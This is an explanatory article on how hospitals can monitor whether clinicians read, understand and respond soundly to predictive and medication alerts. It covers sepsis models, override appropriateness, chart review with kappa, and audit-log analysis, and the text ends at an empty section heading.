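# Monitoring whether clinicians review and correctly interpret AI-generated alerts after deployment

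## What it means to review and interpret a clinical alert

A clinical alert is a software message that warns a clinician of a possible problem with a particular patient. Many alerts in hospital record systems follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. A predictive alert is based on a model's estimate that something is present or will happen, such as sepsis (life-threatening organ damage that an infection can set off), a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. Some clinics now also use language models to comment on a consultation based on the clinician's notes.

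An accurate alert helps a patient only if a clinician reads it, interprets it correctly and responds sensibly. Checking whether this happens after deployment is a separate task from checking the model. Hospitals seem to publish little about either. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of models in daily hospital use, found few papers that described ongoing monitoring of any kind. The easiest evidence to collect about clinicians is the acknowledgement, the recorded click that closes or accepts an alert, but a clinician may click without having read or understood the alert, or may respond poorly afterwards.

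### From the model to the bedside

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly every part of a sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego. In December 2022 the university's two emergency departments switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that scores patients every hour on their risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the score is above a threshold when a nurse opens the patient's chart, an alert warns that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, lists the main factors behind the score and offers three buttons: "No infection suspected", "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "Will notify MD immediately". The nurse can message the physician from the same window. The physician then decides whether to order antibiotics and fluids, which someone must then give to the patient.

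Record software captures the steps of this path unevenly.

| Step | What the software records | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The model fires | The score, the time, the input data | Patients the model missed, until a diagnosis turns up |
| The alert reaches the right person | The account that received it | Whether that person makes the decision |
| The clinician opens it | The time of display or of a click | Whether anyone looked at the screen |
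| The clinician reads it | At most, how long it stayed on screen | Which words the clinician took in |
| The clinician understands it | Nothing, unless someone types a comment | What the clinician took it to mean |
| The clinician decides | The button pressed, any change of orders | The reasons, and decisions that came before the alert |
| Staff carry out the decision | Orders, doses, transfers | Undocumented phone calls, bedside checks and closer watching |

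An alert can easily fail to reach the person making the decision. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, followed 14 specialty teams, 46 doctors in all, on their rounds. Senior doctors led the prescribing decisions but rarely used the ordering system. Junior doctors entered most of the orders, received the alerts, nearly always ignored them and never mentioned them to the other doctors on the round. The audit log (the time-stamped record of who opened, viewed or changed what) of such a round would record a qualified doctor dismissing alerts, but not that the person deciding had never heard of them. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* describes a similar arrangement on one ward of an English hospital, where junior doctors transcribed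 the consultants' decisions. Prescribers in that study overrode alerts (carried on with the original plan) significantly more often during rounds than outside them.

San Diego sent its alert to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and no particular chart open. The nurse then has to pass the alert on to a physician. For more than half of the alerts, nurses chose "Will notify MD immediately", which records only that they intended to do so. Boussina and colleagues found some evidence that the calls took place. Using a statistical model, they estimated that an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage when the nurse had chosen that response, and 14.5 hours after triage when the nurse had chosen "No infection suspected". But nurses presumably choose the first response for patients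 who look ill, and those patients get antibiotics sooner anyway. Adjusting for age, other diseases and baseline organ function can only partly remove that difference.

An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician answers or closes it, so a record that it opened is no evidence of interest. Opening a non-interruptive alert is a choice, so it is some evidence of interest, but a clinician who leaves one unopened may still have read the gist from an icon or a coloured score.

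The last step can mislead even when the log looks complete. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, examined 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log recorded that doctors overrode 200 of them and changed the order in the other 182. But the charts showed that many doctors had withdrawn an order after the alert and then entered the same order again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brought the total to 355.

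### Seen, understood, and soundly answered

A logged response to an alert doesn't show whether the clinician saw the alert, understood it, or responded soundly. For example, when a nurse presses "No infection suspected", the log entry is the same whatever her reason. She may have read the alert, gone to the bedside and found that the patient's pulse was fast because his wrist was broken. She may have closed the window by reflex. Or she may have mistakenly taken the alert to mean that the patient already had sepsis, and dismissed it because he had no fever.

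Reviewing an alert, understanding it and responding correctly do not always go together. About one COMPOSER alert in five is correct, so a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right about four times in five. A physician can also read an alert carefully, understand exactly what the score means and still choose badly. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* gives a small example, from direct observation, of inaction with different causes. One nurse did not know that her patient had a high early-warning score, while others justified doing nothing by saying that such readings were usual for the patient. Counting high scores that got no response would not distinguish these cases, though the first calls for better delivery and the others for someone to check the nurses' judgement against the chart.

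Interviews are a more direct way to learn what clinicians were thinking. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and grouped their accounts by stage of thought. Some doctors didn't notice an alert, some recognised it by its title or colour and read no further, some no longer considered its content because they assumed they knew it, and some dismissed it out of habit. But doctors also found some alerts useful even when they overrode them quickly, because the alerts had made them briefly consider the issue, so a fast dismissal is weak evidence of neglect. Hospitals also can't assume that the response a doctor selects reflects the doctor's actual reasoning. One doctor said that nobody had explained how to respond, "So you just choose something that makes sense."

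Studies also differ in what they count as a response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it pointed to. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* uses a stricter measure, which counts actions such as placing an order, documenting a diagnosis or opening a set of orders, but not an acknowledgement alone. Two hospitals could therefore report the same uptake (the share of alerts that clinicians open, evaluate or act on) while measuring different things, so the figure is usable only alongside its numerator and denominator.

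### How clinicians misread alerts

Misreading an alert means drawing a conclusion that its content does not support. With predictive alerts, the most obvious case is mistaking a risk score for a diagnosis. A nurse who phones to say that the computer has found sepsis has reported more than the alert contained. A physician who ordered antibiotics on every COMPOSER alert without examining anyone would treat about four patients without sepsis for each patient with it. Boussina and colleagues found lower sepsis mortality after the launch, but they acknowledge that they did not measure what happened to patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so their results cannot show how often this occurred.

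A subtler mistake is to read a score that ranks patients by risk as a probability. The Deterioration Index is a model from Epic, a vendor of health record systems. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted it since 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Its score runs from 0 to 100, and Stanford Hospital set its alert at 65. Only about 20% of the alerts at that cutoff were correct in the validation reported in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, so a score of 65 does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration. A model can rank patients well even if its scores don't match how often the event happens. Calibration is the agreement between the stated risk and the observed frequency, and *Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists it among the few things a clinician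 must understand to use a sepsis score safely.

Showing a true percentage would help some clinicians more than others. In the interviews for *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, doctors found ordinal risk scores arbitrary compared with the probability of a specific event. Nurses cared more about what they should do at each score, and one nurse consultant doubted that many clinicians think in probabilities.

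Clinicians can also mistake a prediction for a finding about the patient's current condition. COMPOSER's score concerns the next four hours, and Stanford validated the Deterioration Index for events 6 to 18 hours ahead. A nurse who dismisses an alert because the patient looks comfortable at the bedside has checked at best half of what matters, since the patient could still deteriorate later. This mistake is hard to distinguish from good practice in a chart review, because the nurse did examine the patient and recorded accurate observations.

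Then there is silence taken as reassurance. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low score as positive evidence that the patient is safe. With COMPOSER, silence has several possible causes besides a healthy patient:

- The hospital set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, so about one case in five falls below it.
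- No nurse has the chart open.
- The patient's data differ too much from the training data, and the model returns "indeterminate".
- A nurse has already answered an alert. "No infection suspected" blocks further alerts for 8 hours and the other two buttons for 12.

The last cause matters because the block on repeat alerts lasts at least twice as long as the period the score covers. A nurse who correctly dismisses an alert at noon will not get another before 8 p.m., no matter how high the score rises.

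It is uncertain how often clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they worked without it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, by Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), only four of 65 radiologists agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly after the software had marked it negative. The survey is weak evidence, because people may not notice their attention slackening or may not want to admit it. This reliance is also hard to monitor, because when no alert appears there is no click to study. A hospital has to start with patients who deteriorated without a warning and work backwards.

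### Positive predictive value and alert fatigue

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct:

Positive predictive value = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

The positive predictive value of an alert, meaning the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the patients as well as on the model. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 emergency patients develop sepsis, and that an alert fires for 40 of them and for 160 of the other 950. The positive predictive value is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same model with the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 8 correct alerts and about 167 false ones, for a positive predictive value below 5%. Clinicians there should dismiss a far larger share of alerts, and a manager who compared override rates between the two sites would wrongly fault them for doing so.

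Long runs of false alerts cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts because they see them so often. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that are usually both called alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort. In desensitisation, they respond less and less to the same alert as it grows familiar. Overload calls for cutting uninformative alerts, while desensitisation calls for retiring or redesigning old ones.

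They tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any reminder, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders repeated for the same patient was associated with a further 10% reduction. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly launched reminders did not decline steadily either, though that test covered only six reminders. On this evidence, overload is the better explanation, at least for reminders in primary care. Many of the Australian doctors, by contrast, described growing used to alerts over time.

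Fatigue can also lead to more alerts, which then worsen it. Amusa and colleagues describe an early-warning alert at two Duke University hospitals that fired 175,357 times, more than 100 times in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the system had no measurable effect on deaths or intensive care transfers. According to *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, when a nurse ignored the alert, the software fired it again for the same patient. Some of the ignored alerts must therefore have been repeats. A hospital that counts patients as well as alerts can tell whether nurses are ignoring alerts for many patients or repeated alerts for a few.

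### Two wards with the same override rate

Two hypothetical wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct (a positive predictive value of 20%). Each ward dismisses 800 alerts and follows 200.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed | 180 | 40 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 20 | 160 |
| False alerts followed | 20 | 160 |
| False alerts dismissed | 780 | 640 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |

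Staff in Ward A tell correct alerts from false ones, but staff in Ward B dismiss 80% of both, as they would if they chose at random. Calculating separate error rates for correct and false alerts shows this difference.

Correct alerts dismissed (M) = correct alerts dismissed ÷ all correct alerts

False alerts followed (F) = false alerts followed ÷ all false alerts

For ward A, M is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, and F is 20 ÷ 800, or 2.5%. For ward B, M is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%, and F is 160 ÷ 800, or 20%. If p stands for the positive predictive value, the override rate follows from the two:

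Override rate = p × M + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

That is one equation with two unknowns. With p at 20%, every ward whose M is four times its F has an override rate of 80%, including a ward that makes no mistakes, ward B, and wards that do worse than B. Counting clicks can't distinguish these wards, so someone has to establish which alerts were correct.

Pooling all the responses into a single score for soundness does not help much. Ward A responds correctly to 960 alerts in 1,000 and ward B to 680. A third ward that dismissed everything unread would respond correctly to 800, and so would look better than ward B while missing every patient the alert was meant to catch. The Seoul figures have something of this pattern. The reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but only 28 of the 382 alerts were correct, and doctors had wrongly failed to follow 15 of those 28. That puts M at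 54%. (The sample came from 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, so the figure does not describe the whole department.)

A high M suggests under-reliance, which is dismissing a correct alert when the available information supported it. A high F suggests over-reliance, which is following an incorrect alert when the available information would have shown the error. Automation bias is the tendency towards over-reliance. Neither value proves a fault of judgement. For example, a patient may develop sepsis six hours after a nurse dismissed an alert, yet have shown no sign of it at the time. The dismissal counts towards M, but it is not clear that the nurse did anything wrong. A clinician may also dismiss an alert because treatment has already begun. Sorting such cases requires adjudication, in which experts review the patient's record and judge the alert and the response separately.

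Whether an alert counts as correct can depend on how clinicians responded to it. In the San Diego study, a patient counted as septic only if, among other criteria, staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert and nobody treats the infection, the patient may never meet that definition, in which case the alert is recorded as false and the dismissal as correct.

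## Medication alerts: judging overrides by reviewing patient charts

Researchers have more experience judging overrides of medication alerts than of any other kind. These alerts warn a prescriber that two drugs may interact, that the patient has a recorded allergy, or that a dose looks wrong. They suit chart review because each one follows a written rule. If an alert warns that a patient's kidneys are too weak for a drug, a reviewer can check the kidney test and the guideline and decide whether the prescriber had good reason to override it.

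Prescribers usually override medication alerts. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 73.3% of the allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of all overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a substitute drug because of the patient's kidney function.

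In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies published up to early 2019. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. These ranges are too wide to be much use to a hospital, and some of the extremes are unreliable. For drug interactions, the lowest share is 0%, which comes from just 15 overrides in a study of prescribers who had chosen "inaccurate warning" as their reason. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston co-authored 16 of the 23 studies, so they are also less independent than they might appear.

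One of those 16 tracked whether overrides harmed patients. Between July 2016 and April 2017, prescribers in six of the Brigham's intensive care units saw 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5% of them. The researchers reviewed 2,448 of the overrides, from 712 patient stays, and judged 81.6% appropriate.

### Judging the alert and the response separately

An override is a mistake if the alert was right and sensible otherwise, so a reviewer has to judge the alert as well as the response to it. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012) built a method on this distinction in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* and tried it on medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Experts decide whether the software should have shown the alert. They also decide whether the situation called for a response, and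 how urgently. These judgements combine into four outcomes, shown here with hypothetical prescriptions.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate alert** | Success: a patient's kidney function is too low for metformin, a diabetes drug, and still falling. The doctor reads the alert and stops the drug. | Non-adherence: the doctor gets the same alert for the same patient and renews the full dose. |
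| **Inappropriate alert** | Justifiable override: the record lists an allergy to a tablet that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen. The patient has since taken acetaminophen alone without trouble, and the doctor prescribes it despite the alert. | Unintended adverse consequence: a doctor is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another. The software counts both as active and warns against the combination. The doctor cancels the new drug, and the patient gets neither. |

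The two inappropriate alerts in the table resemble real ones from the Boston units. Prescribers there overrode 99 allergy alerts for acetaminophen, but the recorded allergy was to acetaminophen alone in only 10 of those cases. The software also treated a blood thinner as active while the prescriber was replacing it.

Park and colleagues applied the framework to their 382 emergency department alerts in Seoul. They counted 13 successes, 15 cases of non-adherence, 340 justifiable overrides and 8 unintended adverse consequences, and could not classify the responses to the other 6. They report non-adherence as 3.9% of all alerts, but doctors wrongly dismissed 54% of the appropriate ones.

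The framework also depends on what "appropriate alert" means. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 307 overridden alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh. It counted an alert as appropriately displayed if the alert followed its own rule, and judged the override against the patient's clinical situation. By those tests, 246 alerts and 244 overrides were appropriate, so both were appropriate in at least 183 cases. The table above has no cell for these cases because it treats every override of an appropriate alert as non-adherence. Egg-allergy alerts show this most clearly, since all 40 followed the rule and the reviewers still approved 38 of the overrides.

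The Seoul reviewers set a stricter test, in which an alert had to suit the patient's condition and also have helped the physician with the order. This avoids the Riyadh problem, but it makes the rating of the alert depend partly on how the doctor responded. It is probably better to judge only whether the alert was right for the patient, and to record separately whether the software followed its rule. A hospital needs both answers because a bad rule and a software fault need different fixes.

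### How a chart review works

Prescribers in Riyadh overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years, too many to review every chart, so researchers reviewed a sample. They drew 100 alerts at random for a pilot, used the result to choose a sample size of 307, and took about 37 alerts of each common type. Taking similar numbers of each type allowed them to compare types but made the overall figure misleading. Reviewers approved 79.5% of the sampled overrides, but duplicate-drug alerts made up only about an eighth of the sample, compared with about four-fifths of all overrides in the hospitals. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the approved share to roughly 87%.

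*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers approved 68.2% of these 496 overrides. This sample may suit a hospital that is deciding which prescribers to talk to, but its approval rate can't be applied to the whole practice.

Many studies sample only overrides, so they leave out every case in which a prescriber followed an alert. They therefore miss two of the framework's four outcomes, successes and unintended adverse consequences, and can't calculate F, the share of false alerts that clinicians follow. The Riyadh researchers could not examine accepted alerts because the hospital's reports gave no details of them. The Seoul team sampled changed orders, which revealed that doctors were entering the same order again after the alert had gone.

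Next, the reviewers need written criteria for each type of alert. In Boston, a group from several professions drafted these from guidelines and published studies and revised them until everyone agreed. The criteria covered whether the patient was receiving only comfort care, whether they had taken the drug before and how they had reacted, and whether they already took it at home. For some heart-related alerts, the reviewers also checked the QTc, a measurement from a heart tracing of how long the heart muscle takes to recover after each beat. Drugs that lengthen the QTc can set off a dangerous rhythm.

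Criteria are weaker when they rely only on the prescriber's stated reason. Poly and colleagues note that researchers accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", though nobody had confirmed that the monitoring took place. The Boston researchers propose that if a prescriber chooses "Will monitor" for an alert about digoxin, a heart drug, the software could order a digoxin blood test. A reviewer would then have evidence of what the prescriber did.

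Two people then judge each case without seeing each other's answers. Both reviewers in Boston were clinical pharmacists, while the Seoul panel consisted of a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all cases fall on one side. Suppose two reviewers each call 92% of responses appropriate. They would agree by chance on about 85% of cases (0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08). If they actually agree on 89.4%, kappa is about 0.28, and they disagree on about 11% of cases, which is more than the 8% that each reviewer calls inappropriate.

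Park and colleagues report that same kappa, 0.28, for the appropriateness of physicians' responses, and 0.47 for the alerts. Their count of 15 cases of non-adherence is therefore softer than it looks. The Riyadh pilot had values of 0.71 for overrides and 0.62 for alert display. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the values ran from 0.79 to 0.97. The Boston intensive care study lies in that range, with a kappa of 0.89 and raw agreement of 92.1%. (Those two numbers fit together oddly. With a plain yes-or-no judgement and 81.6% of overrides appropriate, 92.1% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.74, so the reviewers may have scored something finer.)

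The Seoul doctors used a non-interruptive system that did not collect reasons for overrides, and the researchers say this made their judgements more subjective. That may explain part of the gap. But high agreement does not show that the judgements are correct, because two pharmacists who apply the same criteria will agree even where the criteria are wrong.

Reviewers settle the remaining disputes by discussion, and a third person decides if that fails. In Boston the third person was a physician with experience in medication safety. The Riyadh pair resolved every dispute in their pilot by discussion. Reviewers agree by definition after discussion, so only a kappa calculated beforehand measures reliability. Keeping a category for cases that nobody can decide, as the Seoul team did, also seems wise, because forcing a verdict hides how little information the chart contained.

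### Why a high override rate may reflect a poor alert

The share of overrides that reviewers approve varies greatly by alert type, and it also varies from place to place for the same type. The drug-interaction figure in the first column comes from Poly and colleagues.

| Overrides judged appropriate | Nanji and colleagues, inpatients | Boston intensive care | Alsaidan and colleagues, Riyadh |
|---|---|---|---|
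| Duplicate drug | 98% | – | 86.5% |
| Drug allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% | 62.2% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Dose | – | 43.9% | 88.9% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% | – |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% | – |

Kidney alerts show the widest gap, and the Boston researchers attribute much of it to a change of software. The hospital had spent years tailoring the alerts in the record system it had built itself. In May 2015 it moved to a commercial system without that tailoring, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the intensive care study concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the old system had no kidney alerts. The researchers considered the electrolyte alerts clinically insignificant. Prescribers overrode 97.1% of the kidney alerts in the new system and were mostly right to do so.

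*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers in outpatient clinics overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney-related medication alerts, a lower rate than in intensive care. But reviewers judged only 85 of the 289 overrides they examined (29.4%) appropriate. A manager who ranked the two settings by override rate would send help to the intensive care units, although the clinics needed it more.

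Age alerts in the Boston units support the same conclusion. Prescribers overrode only 2.3% of them, but reviewers found 85.7% of those overrides inappropriate. The researchers suggest that prescribers accepted age alerts so often because these alerts were the most specific to the patient. An override is more likely to be a mistake when the alert is usually right.

Some rules produce false alerts because of how they are designed. A doctor in Riyadh who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose could set off several duplicate-drug alerts. These alerts made up almost 80% of all alerts at the two hospitals, where inpatient orders generated 323 alerts per 100 drugs. Doctors who override nearly all duplicate-drug alerts may still be interpreting them correctly.

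Prescribers can be wrong to override an alert even when most alerts of that type are unwarranted. One review examined 600 overridden kidney-related medication alerts from hospital inpatients between May 2017 and April 2018. Half advised changing the dose, and half advised avoiding the drug. Prescribers at that hospital overrode every alert of both types during the year. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the dose overrides appropriate, as expected when only 12.5% of those alerts should have fired. But prescribers also dismissed all the warranted dose alerts, and about a quarter of their overrides of alerts to avoid a drug were inappropriate.

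An average for a whole alert type can also hide differences within it. In the Boston study, reviewers approved 89.1% of overrides when the drug matched an ordinary recorded allergy, but 69.0% when the allergy was potentially life-threatening. The second group had only 29 overrides, so the estimate is rough, but these are the overrides a hospital would most want to examine.

### What reviewers know and what charts omit

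Reviewers read the chart after the event, so they know how things turned out. The usual worry is that this makes them too harsh, because a bad outcome makes the earlier decision look careless, but it can also make them too lenient. In the outpatient kidney study, most of the overrides that reviewers approved involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in kidney function. Reviewers could see from later tests that the drop was temporary, but a doctor looking at one low result often could not. Some of those doctors may have reasoned correctly from earlier results, while others may have ignored the alert and been lucky.

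The usual response is to show reviewers only what was known when the alert appeared. Someone has to use the time stamps in the record to remove later test results, notes and outcomes from the chart, which takes time. For a kidney alert, the reviewer would see the low result and whatever preceded it, and would judge on that basis whether the prescription was reasonable.

A strict cut-off removes hindsight, but it can also remove the doctor's explanation, because doctors often write their notes hours after they place an order and may not explain it anywhere else. One compromise is for reviewers to judge the case twice, first on the record as it stood at the time and then with the prescriber's own later note added, and to keep both verdicts. If the second verdict is more favorable, reviewers can't tell from the chart whether the note supplied a real reason or was written to justify the decision.

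Charts also leave out what people said, saw and assumed. A prescriber may have phoned a kidney specialist or known the patient for ten years. Reviewers tend to assume that a prescriber who documented no reason had none, so they overcount mistakes. Override comments sometimes give the reason, but direct observation is better where a hospital can afford it. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, researchers watched prescribers on three cardiology wards respond to 199 alerts and interviewed prescribers afterward. The prescribers overrode 69% of the alerts. Being watched may change how people behave, so a small observed sample works best as a check on the chart review.

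Reviewing charts takes skilled staff a long time. Counting how often clinicians act on alerts takes less time, and *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* does this for 96 alerts, but a doctor who acts on a false alert is then counted as a success. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*, propose speeding up the reviews with a web-based dashboard. One view shows the alert's details and another shows the patient's history, so reviewers can see events in context without searching the whole record.

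### Harm after an override

The Boston researchers also looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medication, after the overrides in their sample. The patient had received the drug in 1,636 cases. One reviewer summarised the notes and test results, and two others judged the likelihood and severity of harm without knowing whether the override had been classed as appropriate. They found 56 events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

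This is good evidence that the reviewers' verdicts are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the overrides caused the injuries. The researchers classed only 4 of the 56 events as definite. The other 52 could have had another cause. For example, a patient in intensive care may become confused from illness or a sedative. One patient already had a dangerously long QTc on admission, received trazodone despite an alert about its interaction with a drug taken at home, and was also taking quetiapine. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The override may have contributed, but a chart review can't establish how much.

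The comparison is also partly circular. Most of the drug-interaction alerts in the sample concerned drugs that lengthen the QTc. Reviewers judged overrides partly by the patient's QTc before treatment, and a QTc above 500 milliseconds counted as an adverse event. A patient who started with a high QTc was therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds, whatever the prescriber did. The analysis did not adjust for starting QTc. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays 2.25 days longer, but patients with more complicated illnesses stay longer and receive more drugs.

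The published rates also imply that roughly three-quarters of the 56 events followed overrides that reviewers had approved, because approved overrides were much more common. An approved override can still lead to harm, since a doctor may accept a known risk for a patient who needs the drug. Most inappropriate overrides caused no detectable harm during the hospital stay. Injury counts are therefore a poor substitute for adjudicating overrides, but they are more useful for deciding which types of alert to adjudicate first.

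### When the alert is a prediction

Reviewers of medication alerts can judge them against a rule that existed before the drug was prescribed. The Riyadh pharmacists could check an egg-allergy alert against its rule, and then ask whether the rule made sense for that patient. A sepsis alert from a model like COMPOSER has no such clinical rule, because the software shows the alert when a score passes a threshold. Confirming that the score passed the threshold tests the software, but gives almost no evidence about whether the patient needed attention.

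That leaves two possible standards, and both have problems. The first is what happened to the patient afterwards. If 100 patients each have a 20% risk of sepsis when the alert appears, about 80 will not develop it. Their alerts will count as false, even though their charts at the time may have looked no different from those of the other 20. The second is whether experts think the record at the time justified concern. But a model may detect a pattern that experts can't see, and they will then call a correct alert baseless.

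Responding to an alert can also change the outcome used to judge it. A kidney test result stays the same whether or not the doctor heeds the alert, but if a nurse takes a deterioration alert seriously and the patient gets prompt treatment, the deterioration may never happen, making the alert look false. Hospitals that respond well could therefore appear to have less accurate alerts. Comparison with a period in shadow mode, when the model runs but clinicians don't see its alerts, can reveal this effect across many patients, but not whether a particular alert was correct.

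Reviewers of predictive alerts also need to count a wider range of responses as appropriate. A medication alert usually concerns one order, which the prescriber either changes or keeps, while a predictive alert might call for a bedside examination, a repeat blood test or closer monitoring. The criteria could require, for example, that a clinician examined the patient within an hour and recorded a decision consistent with the findings.

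Hindsight bias is harder to avoid here, because reviewers often need to know the outcome to judge the alert, but knowing it would bias their judgement of the clinician's response. Reviewers can deal with this by judging the response from the record as it stood at the time, writing down their verdict, and only then looking at the outcome to classify the alert. For language-model alerts, they must also check whether the medical claims in the text are true. Agreement between reviewers will probably be lower than for medication alerts, where the Seoul reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.28 for responses, even with written criteria and familiar drugs.

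## Audit logs: whether an alert was opened and how long it stayed on screen

Chart reviewers can judge what a prescriber did about an alert, but a chart seldom contains evidence that anyone read the alert. Audit logs provide better evidence. Hospitals keep them mainly for security, to find out who looked at a patient's record, but the time stamps also let an analyst work out when a clinician opened an alert, how long it stayed on screen and what the clinician opened next.

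### Following 799 inbox alerts

Researchers at a large medical group in central Massachusetts tried this with non-interruptive alerts. In 2010 and 2011, the group's software had sent alerts to primary care physicians' electronic inboxes when their older patients came home from hospital. The alerts were part of a randomised trial, and they neither increased office visits nor reduced readmissions. The researchers later went to the logs to find out what the physicians had done with them. They followed 799 opened alerts, addressed to 75 physicians, of three types:

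- 593 only gave information about new or high-risk drugs.
- 37 recommended stopping a drug or changing its dose.
- 169 recommended a test, usually a laboratory test to monitor a high-risk drug.

Many of the codes in the log were undocumented, so the researchers created simulated patients, triggered alerts for them, and had a physician open the alerts and click through the charts. A data manager then matched the time of each click to the log to see which code it had produced. Once they knew what the codes meant, the researchers could determine, to the second, when someone had opened each real alert, and what the physician it was addressed to did afterwards.

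They checked whether the physician looked at the patient's record within five minutes of opening the alert, and whether the physician did so by the end of the following day. They included the longer window because physicians may skim their inbox between appointments and return to a problem later.

| | Information only | Medication recommendation | Test recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed the patient's record within five minutes | 28.1% | 54.8% | 47.1% |
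| Did anything in the record by the end of the next day | 64.4% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| Viewed the medication list or ordered a drug by then | 16.0% | 48.6% | 24.3% |
| Viewed or ordered laboratory tests by then | 16.9% | 54.1% | 35.5% |

The first row covers only the 616 alerts that had usable data and were first opened by the physician they were addressed to. The other rows cover all 799. Physicians were more likely to act on an alert that included instructions on what to do, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient, the physician and the state of the inbox. When physicians did not go on to the patient's record, they kept the alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds.

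The measured response rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. Physicians did something in the record after 67.3% of the alerts, but they viewed the medication list or ordered a drug after only 19.3%. The lower figure is the better measure of whether the alerts worked as intended, because all of the alerts concerned medication and the researchers had expected physicians to check the medication list even when an alert gave only information.

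Even that figure may be too high. A physician whose elderly patient has just left hospital will often open the record anyway, perhaps because the patient telephones or has an appointment. The study used only the patients whose physicians received alerts. Comparing their records with those of the trial's group without alerts would have shown how much of this activity was routine. Some of it may have been, since physicians looked at or ordered laboratory tests more often after medication recommendations than after recommendations to order a test. However, there were only 37 medication recommendations, and a doctor changing a dose may well need to see a blood result.

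The logs also missed some activity. A physician who read an alert and telephoned the patient without opening the chart would count as having done nothing. Staff or other clinicians opened 172 of the alerts first, and the log did not show what they passed on. Although the alerts were meant to be time-sensitive, 190 sat unopened for more than 48 hours. A hospital that reported only whether someone eventually opened each alert would miss that delay.

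### Dwell time on interruptive alerts

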